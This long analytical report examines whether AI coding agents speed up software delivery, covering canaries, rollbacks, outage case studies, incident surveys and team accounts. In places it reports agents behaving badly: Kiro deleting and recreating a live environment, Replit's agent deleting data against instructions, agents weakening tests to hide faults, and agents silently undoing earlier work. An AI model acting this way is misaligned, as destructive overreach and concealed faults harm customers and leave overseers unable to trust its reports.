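After the December outage, Cloudflare temporarily stopped all changes to its network. On 1 May 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. Most internal changes to settings now go out in stages, with automatic rollback, as new software already did. If a new file is unreadable, the software keeps using the last good one. Some services have separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first. Cloudflare also uses AI reviewers to check all its code against rules it wrote after the outages.

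Cloudflare therefore chose to release some of its changes more slowly. This seems sensible because a new setting rarely has to reach every machine within seconds, though updates that defend against attackers sometimes do. The judgement on whether the new system would have stopped both outages is Cloudflare's own.

The failure of DynamoDB, a database service that AWS rents to other companies, involved no new release at all. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* blames a fault that had lain hidden in its automation. One program regularly drew up plans for how to direct traffic to DynamoDB's machines. Three copies of a second program put those plans into effect by updating the service's entry in DNS, the internet's address book. Late on 19 October 2025, the following happened in the Northern Virginia region:

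1. One copy fell unusually far behind while working through an old plan.
2. Another copy put a newer plan into effect and started deleting plans that were long out of date.
3. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. It had checked that its plan was new enough, but it had done so before the delay.
4. The other copy deleted the old plan as part of its clean-up. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the automation unable to repair the entry.

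Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. But other AWS services depended on DynamoDB, and some didn't recover until the next afternoon. The system that managed the physical machines customers rent had built up so much overdue work that it could no longer make progress, and AWS had no set procedure for fixing it. AWS turned off the faulty automation worldwide until it could add protections.

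Hall stresses that the published cause was a defect in automation, not AI-written code, though people have linked other outages to AI-written code. A staged rollout might not have caught the defect, because triggering it took an unlikely combination of delays. Limits on what automation can do at once could help more. For example, a rule against leaving a region without any addresses would have blocked the final deletion.

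### What companies can shorten

Some of the waiting is for people to act, not for evidence. AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery* reports that more than a decade ago, Amazon's teams took an average of 16 days to get finished code into production. Building and deploying the code took less than an hour. For almost 14 days, the work waited for somebody to start a build, run tests or deploy. The project that measured this recommended automating those steps. A company that still works this way can save far more time by automating them than by shortening its canary.

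Better signals can shorten the canary. It needs so many requests because new failures are hard to tell apart from ordinary ones. If a fault makes an extra 1% of refunds fail, on top of the 1% that normally do, the canary needs about 2,300 refunds to detect it. At 36 refunds an hour, that takes 64 hours.

The company could instead compare every refund with the card network's records. If the two always agree in normal operation, a single mismatch is enough to signal a problem. The canary then needs to process only about 160 refunds, which takes about four and a half hours, to have an 80% chance of producing a mismatch.

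Ordinary measures can also miss the fault entirely. LeadDev's *AI coding made us faster. Why did incidents increase?* (2026) describes an imagined payment service that stops paying people because AI-written code puts each payment's unique number in the wrong part of the message. The service reports no errors. The article says a canary tracking error rates would have caught the fault within minutes. But with no errors reported, the service would have looked healthy, so the canary would need to count the payments that arrived.

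Dauginis and Chen found similar gaps. During some of their outages, the canary showed fewer errors than the control because only the new version could read data in a new format. They now also track orders through the whole system.

Automatic decisions save time when a change goes wrong. At CloudKitchens, finding a bad deployment and rolling it back by hand could take more than an hour. In Cloudflare's December outage, alarms went off within three minutes, but the company took another 21 minutes to reverse the change.

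Automatic rollback needs reliable alarms. If a system checks 12 independent measures at 5% significance, 46% of good releases will fail at least one. Checking a single measure ten times as the data come in raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%. Sequential tests, which Lonkar discusses, correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. CloudKitchens at first rolled back releases whenever any check failed, which frustrated its engineers. Now only proven checks trigger an immediate rollback, while newer ones alert an engineer or just record the result.

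After these and other improvements, the system caught 82% more bad releases in the third quarter of 2025 than in the second, while the number of releases rose by 28%. Better checks probably explain much of the difference, but a larger share of the releases may also have been bad.

Smaller releases are easier to diagnose and reverse. If a release contains ten changes, a failing canary doesn't show which change is at fault, and a rollback removes all ten. But smaller releases require more canaries, and Google strongly advises running only one at a time, because overlapping ones can distort each other's results. A service whose canaries take 39 minutes can release at most 36 times a day, while one whose canaries take 46 hours can release fewer than four times a week. If agents write 20 changes a week for the slower service, it has to combine them or use shorter canaries that detect only larger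 faults.

AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists skipping the wait as a common mistake. Cloudflare instead overlaps releases of Workers, the service that runs its customers' code. It started more than 50 releases in one week, each spreading in waves while the releases before and after it were still under way. Overlapping releases let a company finish more changes a week but don't get any single change to customers sooner. They also make it harder to tell which release caused a problem.

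Independent services reduce the need for overlap. If refunds and card payments run as separate services, each can have its own canary, and faults in refunds show up more clearly when card payments aren't in the same figures. Richardson (2026) argues in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* that without a suitable design, agents can produce more changes than a company's release system can process, which leads to fewer successful deployments. (Richardson sells advice on designing such systems.) But splitting the service doesn't increase the number of refunds, so the refund canary still has to wait for customers to request them. Separately released services can also fail together, as happened when AWS customers couldn't start new machines because a database had lost its address.

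## Failures after release and the time to repair them

The 100 hours in the refund example leave out repairs after release. A change can pass every test, look healthy on the canary and still fail a week later, and then somebody has to find and repair the fault while shops wait. Agents could make this worse by letting more faults reach users, or by leaving on-call engineers (those who respond to alarms) with code that nobody on the team understands. They could also help by doing some of the investigation.

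### Failures per change, per developer and per month

Suppose the payment company has ten developers who release 100 changes a month, and four of the changes cause incidents. The company then adopts agents and hires two more developers. The 12 developers release 200 changes a month, and six of the changes cause incidents.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 100 changes | 4 | 3 | −25% |
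| Incidents per developer | 0.4 | 0.5 | +25% |
| Incidents per month | 4 | 6 | +50% |

The top row is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to trust the agents' code, and the middle row for a manager worried about tired staff. The last row shows what the shops notice. None of the rows adjusts for the size of the changes, which matters if agents write longer ones. Counting failures also gives a two-minute slowdown the same weight as a day when refunds don't work.

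### Faros's records

Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, has published figures for all three measures. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), published in April, covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over two years. The data come from code repositories, task trackers and incident systems, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), which Faros updated in September, gives newer figures from the latest 12 months.

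| Change from low to high AI use | April | September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | +14.5% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% | +125.4% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | +43.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% | not given |
| Time to repair an incident | not given | +25.8% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% | +76.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% | not given |
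| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% | +71.8% |

Faros takes the top figure in the April column to mean that a merged pull request became more than three times as likely to cause an incident. *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), by the programmer-training company Ardan Labs, points out that the ratio doesn't connect any incident to a particular change.

The April figures also don't fit together. If incidents rose by 57.9% a month and by 242.7% per pull request, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half. Yet Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more. The most likely explanation is that each figure combines the percentage changes of very different teams. Suppose one team goes from one incident per 100 changes to six, a rise of 500%, and another goes from ten to nine, a fall of 10%. The average rise is 245%, but if each team releases 100 changes both before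 and after, total incidents rise by only 36%.

The September figures are easier to believe. Incidents per month slightly more than doubled while incidents per pull request rose by 14.5%, which implies about twice as many pull requests. Faros concludes that the quality of individual changes has stabilised. That may be too optimistic, because most teams were already using AI regularly when the 12 months began, so the 14.5% probably adds to any increase that earlier adoption caused.

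In both columns, the size of pull requests grew faster than the number of bugs in each, so bugs per changed line fell by roughly 15%. But agents tend to write more lines for the same feature, so counting by line makes their work look better than it is. Faros says it intends to check whether larger pull requests explain most of the decline in quality.

In the April report, the ratio of deleted lines to added lines rose by 861%. Developers may have been replacing agents' code that did not work, clearing out old code that nobody previously had time to touch, or improving recent work that they had never much liked. Faros says its data fit all three explanations.

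AI use mostly rises over time, so a comparison of low-use and high-use quarters is largely a comparison of earlier and later ones. Other changes over the same period, such as company growth or stricter recording of incidents, therefore get counted as effects of AI. Chen and Stratton, who had comparison firms, found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests in Faros's April data came from agents working alone, so those data are weak evidence about autonomous agents.

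Incidents per month very probably rose at these companies. The evidence that each change became riskier is much weaker, and some companies report the reverse. The average engineer at Imprint, a credit card company, merges four times as many pull requests as two years ago, according to lethain's post *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026). Incidents there fell by 42% from one half-year to the next, and critical incidents fell by 78%. A drop at one company over one half-year could be luck, but it shows that more changes needn't bring more incidents.

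### What the surveys counted

In the autumn of 2026, several companies that sell engineering tools published surveys about AI and failures. The one from Undo, a debugging company, got the most attention. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), and surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders in July and August. They work at large American and British companies with complex, business-critical software, the kind of company that might buy Undo's product. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of them had seen an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

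Other vendors found similar numbers. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of leaders reported more incidents, and in Qodo's *The AI Coding Paradox*, 89% of organisations had at least one AI-related incident. Harness' *Fast, Fragile, and Burned Out* (2026) is about the people who do the repairs.

| Survey | Who answered | What the company sells | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
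| Undo, in Stokel-Walker | 300 engineering leaders | Debugging tools | Any AI-linked incident in six months: 81% |
| New Relic | 200 technology leaders | Monitoring | Leaders who say incidents have risen: 78% |
| Qodo | 500 American engineers and leaders | Code review tools | Any AI-related incident: 89% |
| Harness | 700 engineers and leaders | Release tools | Evening or weekend work at least weekly, because of releases or failures: 71% |

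Two of the four surveys asked whether an incident had ever happened, or had happened lately, and large companies will nearly always say yes. If a company releases 2,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 1,000 causes an incident, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. The same question about handwritten code would probably get a similar answer.

New Relic's question is better because it is about a trend, though "more incidents" could mean one more or a hundred. According to Faros, 94% of the respondents also rated AI-written code above human code at review. Both answers could be right if a company now releases so much code that failures increase even though the changes are better. The answers also fit the problem described earlier, in which tidy code makes reviewers less suspicious.

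### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, customers couldn't buy anything on Amazon's website or app for almost six hours. They also couldn't see prices or their account data, according to heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, and Amazon blamed a faulty software update. According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, this was one of several serious outages in a single week.

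On 10 March, the Financial Times reported on a note that Amazon had prepared for a meeting about the outages, a story Ars Technica carried as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). In the note, Amazon described a "trend of incidents", listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, and said it had not yet fully established safeguards for new uses of generative AI. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes more of the report. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend the meeting, which was normally optional, and wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

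Amazon disputes most of this. It said in a blog post that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The company told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a routine weekly review and that it had not introduced new approval requirements. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the note, says somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

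Amazon's account and Treadwell's note differ partly in wording. A bad change that an engineer makes on an agent's advice is AI-assisted even though AI didn't write the code, so Amazon's description of that incident is consistent with the note's. The two accounts may also cover different periods, since the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter of 2025. But they can't both be right about the approval rule, unless the note described a rule that Amazon never put into effect or doesn't consider new.

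If the rule did exist, it might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon admits involved AI. An engineer who makes a change by hand after reading an agent's advice may not consider it AI-assisted. At a company where agents contribute to nearly every change, the rule would also send nearly everything to the senior engineers. Sorting changes by the damage they could do would avoid both problems. Hall argues that people who blame a language model for every outage overlook the particular fault that caused it. At Amazon, that fault would be an out-of-date wiki page that both the agent and the engineer trusted.

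### The stages of a repair

Suppose the new refund code creates a fresh unique number on every attempt, and some customers receive £40 instead of £20. The company's response has four stages:

1. Detection: somebody notices that refunds and payments don't match.
2. Diagnosis: the engineers work out which part of the system is paying twice, and why.
3. Mitigation: they stop the harm, perhaps by turning partial refunds off.
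4. Lasting repair: they correct the code, add a test for the mistake and recover the surplus money.

Detecting a failure depends on what the company measures, so understanding the code helps only a little. Orosz gives an example from Anthropic's Claude website. The text box loaded before the customer's subscription details, and when those arrived about a second later, the box reset and deleted whatever the customer had typed. According to Orosz, this happened on every visit by every paying customer, and Anthropic fixed it three days after he complained in public. Nothing had crashed, so a count of errors would have looked normal. About 80% of Anthropic's code comes from Claude Code, but Orosz only assumes that an agent wrote this page.

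Engineers can stop a failure before they know its cause. If customers start getting double refunds within an hour of a release, the engineer on call can roll it back right away and leave the diagnosis until the next morning. Companies that release more changes therefore have good reason to improve their rollbacks first. Spotify improved its rollbacks, among other things, after the number of changes it merged each month more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

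Engineers have to diagnose a failure before they can repair it when stored data rules out a rollback, or when there is no obvious change to roll back. If a fault takes two weeks to appear, a company that releases 100 changes a month has nearly 50 changes that could have caused it, and one that releases 200 has more than 90.

Faros's September figures suggest that repairs are getting slower, with each incident taking 25.8% longer. Together with 125.4% more incidents a month, that would mean about 2.8 times as much total repair time and, by Little's law, 2.8 times as many incidents open at any moment. As with Faros's other figures, the two averages may not describe the same teams. But even if repair time per incident had not changed, the people on call would have had more than twice as much repair work.

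### Diagnosing code that nobody understands

An engineer who investigates the double refunds works backwards from the symptom. Perhaps the shop pressed the button twice, the ledger recorded one refund as two, the card network repeated the payment, or the service retried without a fixed number. Someone who wrote the retry code by hand will think of the last possibility quickly, because they had to decide where to create the number. If an agent made that decision and nobody discussed it, the engineer has to read the code afresh, in the middle of the night, while shops are calling.

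Undo's respondents estimated that 35% of their AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, told Stokel-Walker that an engineer who maintains code an agent generated in seconds may never gain the detailed knowledge the code's author would once have had. He thinks the danger is greatest in old systems full of assumptions that nobody wrote down.

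Lightrun, which sells tools for inspecting running code, commissioned a survey from the research firm Global Surveyz, according to SecurityBrief UK. Respondents said that in 54% of severe incidents, teams found the solution through what experienced colleagues knew, which IT Brief UK calls tribal knowledge, rather than through evidence from monitoring tools or AI. A company that leaves both writing and reviewing code to agents may eventually run short of this knowledge.

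None of these surveys timed a repair. The respondents were guessing how other people spend their week, and time spent debugging includes work on faults that engineers found before release. Teams also had to repair unfamiliar code before agents existed, because the people who wrote it had left. It is plausible but unproved that unfamiliar code makes diagnosis much slower. A fairer test would be to plant the same faults in code that a team wrote and in code that its agents wrote, then time how long the team takes to find them.

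### Agents that respond to incidents

An agent can read a service's logs and the last 50 changes in far less time than a person responding to an alarm. Software companies sell agents for this work as "AI site reliability engineers", after the job title of people who keep services running. Netflix has built its own, which use Claude to sort alarms and trace causes, according to a summary on InfoQ.

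Finding the cause of a failure in a live system is harder than explaining a failed build. Several models did equally well at explaining failed builds in CircleCI's test, and a failed build leaves a log that usually contains the error. In the double refund, every log entry looks correct, and the evidence is in the card network's records. In Lightrun's survey, 97% of leaders said that AI reliability agents lack significant visibility into what their live systems are doing. Lightrun sells tools that provide this visibility, but the point is reasonable, because an agent can't find a fault in data it never sees.

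AI can also mislead people about the cause of a failure. Among Undo's respondents, 93% said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong conclusion about the cause of a problem. Again, the question covered only whether this had ever happened, and engineers make wrong diagnoses too. The Amazon incident is a clearer case because the engineer acted on the agent's outdated advice.

The harm from a wrong diagnosis depends on what the agent is allowed to do next. Suppose an agent investigating the double refunds sees many slow replies from the card network, decides that the service stops trying too early, and proposes more retries. If the agent can only make suggestions, the engineer wastes ten minutes, but if it can change the live system, every extra retry may send another £20.

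Amazon's cloud business had an incident of this kind in mid-December 2025, according to Financial Times reports that Orosz quotes. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to calculate their costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. Orosz blames the engineer who gave the agent such wide permission, but adds that engineers are still learning how agents will use it.

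If letting an agent act without asking saves 15 minutes per incident, one 13-hour mistake uses up the savings from 52 incidents. So it makes sense to base permission on the action rather than the agent. An agent could turn off a feature flag or roll back a release by itself, because a person can reverse either within minutes. Deleting data, changing how the service pays people or replacing a whole environment should wait for a person's approval, however strong the evidence for the diagnosis. The systems that carry out the actions need to enforce these limits, since the agent that deleted Replit's customer data did so despite instructions not to.

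Measured results from real teams are scarce. Alenezi cites one study, by Gunawan and colleagues, of a team that added AI to its testing and release process. Recovery time fell from 4.2 to 2.8 hours, and the change failure rate fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. The study covers 42 changes, so if half came before the AI and half after, the lower rate amounts to about one fewer failed change.

### A simulation of both kinds of AI

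Alenezi used a simulation to estimate what such small studies can't. It models a team of eight developers over a year of writing, review, testing, release, failure and repair. One setting controls the share of changes that AI writes, and another controls how much agents do in the rest of the pipeline, where they write tests, repair failed builds, speed up releases and help to diagnose incidents. Alenezi ran the model for a weak team, with two reviewers, poor tests and a release every 16 working hours, and for a strong team, with four reviewers, good tests and a release every two hours.

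The table gives the results with each kind of AI at three-quarters of its maximum, averaged over 100 runs.

| | No AI | AI-written code | Pipeline agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak team: change failure rate | 23.5% | 31.4% | 16.7% | 28.9% |
| Weak team: failures per week | 0.85 | 1.64 | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| Weak team: recovery time (hours) | 8.9 | 12.9 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Strong team: change failure rate | 1.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
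| Strong team: failures per week | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Strong team: recovery time (hours) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With both kinds of AI, each team repairs failures faster than it did without AI, but has more than twice as many. The weak team's hours of failure rise from roughly eight a week to 14. AI-written code also raises that team's deployments from 3.6 a week to 5.2, but all the extra deployments are unplanned repairs.

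In the model, faster writing is the largest single cause of the higher failure rate, even though it doesn't affect the quality of each change. The weak team still releases on the same schedule, so each release contains more changes and is more likely to include a faulty one.

In the model, pipeline agents give the strong team more failures per week, a result Alenezi hadn't expected. Alenezi assumes that when an agent repairs a failed build, it hides 15% of the faults instead of fixing them, for example by weakening a test. Suppose 100 faults reach the strong team's tests. Without agents, the tests miss 15. With agents, better tests miss only 10.5, but the agents then hide about ten of the faults the tests caught, so about 21 get through. For the weak team, about 39 get through with agents, down from 45 without them. The strong team has more to lose because its tests catch more faults for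 an agent to hide. On these assumptions, agents let more faults through overall once they hide more than about 7% of the faults in a strong team's failed builds, or 26% in a weak team's.

Nobody has directly measured the effects of AI that Alenezi's model assumes. Alenezi assumed that AI-written changes are 50% longer, contain 35% more faults per line and take 40% longer to diagnose, drawing on related studies where there were any. To test how much these assumptions mattered, Alenezi reran the model with 600 different combinations of values. AI-written code raised the failure rate in about 97% of them, including many in which it had fewer faults per line than human code.

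Pipeline agents shortened recovery in every combination Alenezi modelled, but this is weak evidence about real agents. The model assumed that agents saved at least 10% of diagnosis time, so they could never mislead anyone. It also included no action that makes an outage worse, such as deleting an environment.

Alenezi also assumes that developers never run out of work, so time saved on one change goes straight into the next. When Alenezi held the number of changes constant instead, AI-written code raised the weak team's failure rate by 6.1 percentage points rather than 7.9, and no longer lengthened its lead time. A company can partly choose between these cases by deciding whether its developers spend the saved time on more changes or on more careful ones.

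The simulation may also explain a disagreement between DORA and Faros. DORA's 2025 report described AI as an amplifier of a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, so good engineering should offer some protection. Faros found that teams with mature practices deteriorated as much as everyone else. In the simulation, AI-written code adds 7.9 percentage points to the weak team's failure rate and only 1.5 to the strong team's. But the weak team's rate rises by 34% and the strong team's by 84%, because the strong team's rate started much lower. Faros reports percentage changes, which would hide the protection that good engineering provides.

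Alenezi calculated that detecting a rise of about four percentage points in the failure rate at real companies would require around 48 teams, followed for a year with perfect records. Testing whether strong teams are affected less would require nearly 400 teams.

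## Teams that report faster delivery from start to finish

Most of the evidence on finished work is averaged over hundreds of companies or thousands of developers, which can hide teams that reorganised everything around agents and got faster at every stage. Several such teams have published numbers, and if even a few of them are right, other stages can get faster as well as writing code. However, nearly all of these teams are describing their own work, and some sell coding agents.

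### Four teams that reorganised around agents

In late August 2025, three engineers at OpenAI started a new product in an empty repository, with a rule that no person would write any of its code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that five months later Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had written about a million lines. The team, by then seven people, had merged about 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. Hundreds of OpenAI staff and some outside testers have used the product.

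These figures imply about 670 lines per pull request. To review everything, each engineer would have to read more than 2,300 lines a day, which would take nearly 12 hours at 200 lines an hour. Instead, agents review each other's changes, and human review is optional. Checking that the product worked then became the slowest step, so the team gave the agent a separate running copy of the application for each change, with a browser and access to the logs. The agent can now reproduce a bug, fix it and record a video of the result.

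A Place for Mom, which helps families find care for older relatives, built its Grace platform with agents from the first commit and has run it in production since November 2025. According to AAIF, an industry foundation, the team opened 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 of them, or 81%. Each change goes through ten stages of automated review. AAIF published these figures to promote a conference talk by Austin Brown, an engineer at the company, and gives no failure rate or earlier output for comparison. Work that used to take an engineer two days now takes two hours, but the engineer may not know the code well enough to repair it in the middle of the night, a problem Brown calls "comprehension debt".

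*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a system of agents that test software by using it as customers would. The system ran on two products at Almanak, a company that makes software for trading digital currencies. The agents pick something the product is supposed to do, try it, write a ticket for whatever breaks, fix it and rerun the tests. In seven weeks they produced 1,094 merged pull requests without breaking anything that had worked before.

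The loop's own checks found no regressions, but those checks had gaps. For about 20 rounds, one set of tests checked nothing because an access key was missing. Roy also says that agents resolving merge conflicts sometimes undid earlier work without telling anyone, and a person had to notice and reverse it, which most people would call a regression. The loop has no access to the live products, so its record of no outages is weak evidence of what happens after a release.

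The fourth team makes Claude Code at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who leads it, said in June that Claude Code writes all of its own code and that he hadn't written a line by hand in eight months. According to his account in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), review became the slowest step once agents had removed the delay in writing code. Anthropic now has several Claude instances review each change together, at considerable expense, before a person approves it. Cherny said maintainability and security became the next problems, and the team has automated some of the work on both.

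Fiona Fung, the director of engineering who listed verification, review and security as her team's slow steps, says in *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) that new engineers ship real code within their first week. She advises other managers to track how long pull requests take but gives no times for her own team. Her account is therefore weaker evidence of faster delivery from start to finish than of faster code writing.

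### The conditions these teams share

These teams mostly work on new code. OpenAI and A Place for Mom started without existing code, and Claude Code has been public for less than two years. Almanak's trading software was older, but it already had about 6,400 unit tests when the team began using agents.

Mistakes also take little effort to correct, at least at OpenAI, where staff can put up with a broken internal tool for an hour. Lopopolo's team lets few checks block a merge and often just reruns flaky tests, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces few changes. PostHog, which sells tools for analysing how people use software, takes a similar view in *10,000 PRs a month is easy*. It has always cared more about fixing things quickly than about never breaking them.

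Teams that report faster delivery from start to finish depend on few people outside the team. Depending on others can stall the work. On one of Almanak's products, the agents ran out of useful work for about 40 rounds because every remaining task needed a change to a separate codebase that they couldn't edit. They produced many changes again once those obstacles were gone.

The teams have also added checks that don't rely on the agent's opinion of its own work. An Almanak agent once built a service for testing trading strategies on past data. All 38 of its unit tests passed, but the service failed every job because the agent had never connected it to any data. Now the agent must write instructions for using each new feature, and a second agent follows them without seeing the code. The second agent uses a deliberately weak model, since a strong one might infer what the instructions left out.

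The payment company would meet few of these conditions if its system were ten years old. Some of the refund rules would be unwritten, known only to the two people who understand the ledger. The card network belongs to somebody else. A wrong refund may be impossible to recover. Roy advises against using the Kitchen Loop where the consequences of failure can't be undone and there is no strong outside check.

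The company could still copy much of OpenAI's approach by writing its rules down, building a simulated card network and letting agents do the first review. In an invented and probably generous example, writing might fall from 30 hours to 8, testing from 10 to 4, review from 20 to 8 and specification from 15 to 10. With the same 25-hour rollout, the change would take 55 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 1.8. A tenfold speedup like the one OpenAI estimates would require finishing in ten hours, less than half the time the canary needs to process enough refunds. OpenAI's team could go faster partly because it had no such wait.

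### Older systems

Microsoft used its agent on the .NET runtime, which runs programs written in C# and related languages, so a mistake there can affect a vast number of programs. In ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 of them, or 61%. The changes averaged about 180 added lines. A Place for Mom merged more than five times as many pull requests in the same length of time. The 535 exclude changes that people wrote themselves, so they don't show how fast the whole team worked.

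Teams working on older software can still deliver faster. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, went from 30 to 70 pull requests a day on a running service without a spectacular failure caused by AI. It credits reviews, feature flags, scheduled deployments, limited permissions and barriers that stop a fault in one component from spreading. It had these protections before it adopted agents, so they required no extra work.

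At monday.com, which makes work management software, an agent called Morphex helps split one large, old program into smaller ones while customers use it. *Morphex Monthly* (2026), a post written in the agent's voice, reports 151 merged pull requests and 45 releases in 30 days, with ten people contributing. Releases are closer to what customers receive than merges are, but the post's headline numbers don't show how many releases the same people made before.

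Some of the largest reported gains come from replacing old code:

- A developer rewrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in a different programming language in six days. Cherny estimates that a team without agents would have needed about a year.
- Salesforce says that one of its teams finished a migration in 13 days that would have taken 231 person-days, and calls this 18 times faster.
- NRC Health, which runs surveys for health-care organisations, replaced an 18-year-old survey platform in 90 days with two engineers, according to Warner (2026), in *Production > Prototype*. The old platform supported 30% to 40% of its revenue, and replacing it saved $500,000 in payments to a supplier.

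Salesforce's figure depends on how many people worked during those 13 days. If three people did, they spent 39 person-days and were about six times as efficient. Lichtenberg also warns against generalising from Bun, because the developer who rewrote it had created the project and knew it better than anyone.

Agents are well suited to replacing an old system because the team can run the old and new systems on the same inputs and compare the results. The old system's behavior also serves as the specification, so nobody has to debate it at length. The partial refund lacks this advantage because nothing in the payment company's system shows what should happen to a leftover penny.

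There is less evidence about companies that move money. Port's *Inside the Software Factory*, a collection of case studies by a company that sells tools for engineering teams, reports that an agent at Ramp, which provides company cards and payments, writes three in four merged pull requests. Ramp may be producing much more software, or the agent may be writing code that people used to write. The credit card company Imprint is the better example, because its incidents fell as output rose. Neither account shows how long it now takes to change the code that moves the money.

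### Volume, value and selection

Most of these reports count merged pull requests. Fin, which makes a customer service agent, reports in *2×* that it doubled its merged pull requests per research and development employee in nine months. It concedes that the measure is easy to criticise, but argues that each merge is a small improvement to the product. Fung warns managers not to confuse throughput with success, and Anthropic has called its eightfold rise in code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of its productivity gain.

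Accounts that time the whole cycle are more useful. Malguitou and Bichard set up 16 automated workflows on a project at Ona, which sells environments for running agents. The median time from opening an issue to closing it was 38 minutes, and about 87% of the merged work involved no person. This is a vendor's demonstration, and the 38 minutes exclude the time a person or agent spent deciding what the issue should ask for.

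NRC Health's account comes closest to measuring value, since it describes a system customers depend on and a bill the company no longer pays. OpenAI reports that hundreds of colleagues used its product, but that doesn't show how much they gained. None of the accounts includes a comparable team that worked without agents.

Published accounts may also overrepresent the most successful teams. Suppose 500 teams reorganise around agents, and the typical team finishes 15% more work while ten teams double their output. If only those ten write about it, readers will expect to double theirs, even though every article is true. Companies also choose which projects to try first, and would sensibly start with a new product rather than their ledger software. Teams may also report while things are going well. The Kitchen Loop's results cover seven weeks and OpenAI's cover five months, and Lopopolo says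 nobody on the OpenAI team knows how such a codebase will hold up over years.

Cherny recommends "shootouts", in which a company gives Claude Code to one team but not another and compares their speed, security and polish. Assigning the tool at random across enough teams would solve most of the selection problem, though METR found that many developers won't agree to work without AI.

A few small teams do seem to have finished whole products much sooner than they would have without agents, and selection can't explain every case. So the claim that only writing code gets faster is too strong. The typical company's gain is probably much closer to that of the 655 firms, which resolved 13.7% more issues after adopting agents.

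### What it costs to get there

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that organisations usually get slower before they get faster, a pattern known as a J-curve. People take time to learn the tools, spend longer checking output they don't trust, and find that their testing and approval steps can't handle the extra code. The report's example is a company with 500 technical staff who cost $176,000 each.

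| First year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training, at $9,600 a person | $4,800,000 |
| Licences, at $250 a person | $125,000 |
| Usage fees, at $80 a person | $40,000 |
| Infrastructure | $100,000 |
| Output lost during the early dip | $3,300,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$8,365,000** |
| Working time saved | about $11,000,000 |
| Revenue from six extra features | about $1,000,000 |
| Extra downtime | −$344,000 |
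| **Total return** | **about $11,600,000** |

In DORA's illustrative example, a company gets back 39% more than it spent and recovers its costs in about eight months. DORA assumes the company loses 15% of its output for three months, but says nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last.

The evidence for the initial dip is mixed. Lopopolo's team made slower progress than it expected at first, because the agent lacked the tools and instructions it needed. But the open-source projects that adopted Cursor surged in the first month, and the gain faded within two months. Companies that have to change their approval and testing processes may well see a dip that small projects don't.

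The return depends mostly on the time saved. The $11 million is 12.5% of the company's total pay, after subtracting the time staff spend on extra failures. If the true figure were about 9%, the company would only break even in the first year. DORA cites research in which AI raised productivity by 35% to 40% on simple new code but often by 10% or less on complex old code, so a company with a ten-year-old system could easily fall short.

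The usage fees in DORA's example look far too low for agents. *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026) reports that LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags, budgeted $10,000 for running models on a six-week project to rewrite 66,000 lines of its oldest code. That is a quarter of what DORA's example company spends on usage for all 500 people in a year. If usage cost about $550 a month per person, the company's entire first-year gain would disappear. DORA notes that the price of querying a model fell by a factor of 280 in two years, but some agents at OpenAI work on one task for more than six hours, which takes far more queries than asking a chatbot a question.

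Roy reports a much smaller bill of about $350 a month in subscriptions and computing for both products, or 38 cents per merged pull request. Seven weeks at that rate comes to about $565, or about 52 cents per merged pull request. Neither figure includes the pay of whoever designed the checks. Roy estimates the human effort at 30 to 60 minutes a week once everything works, and more when merges or outside services go wrong.

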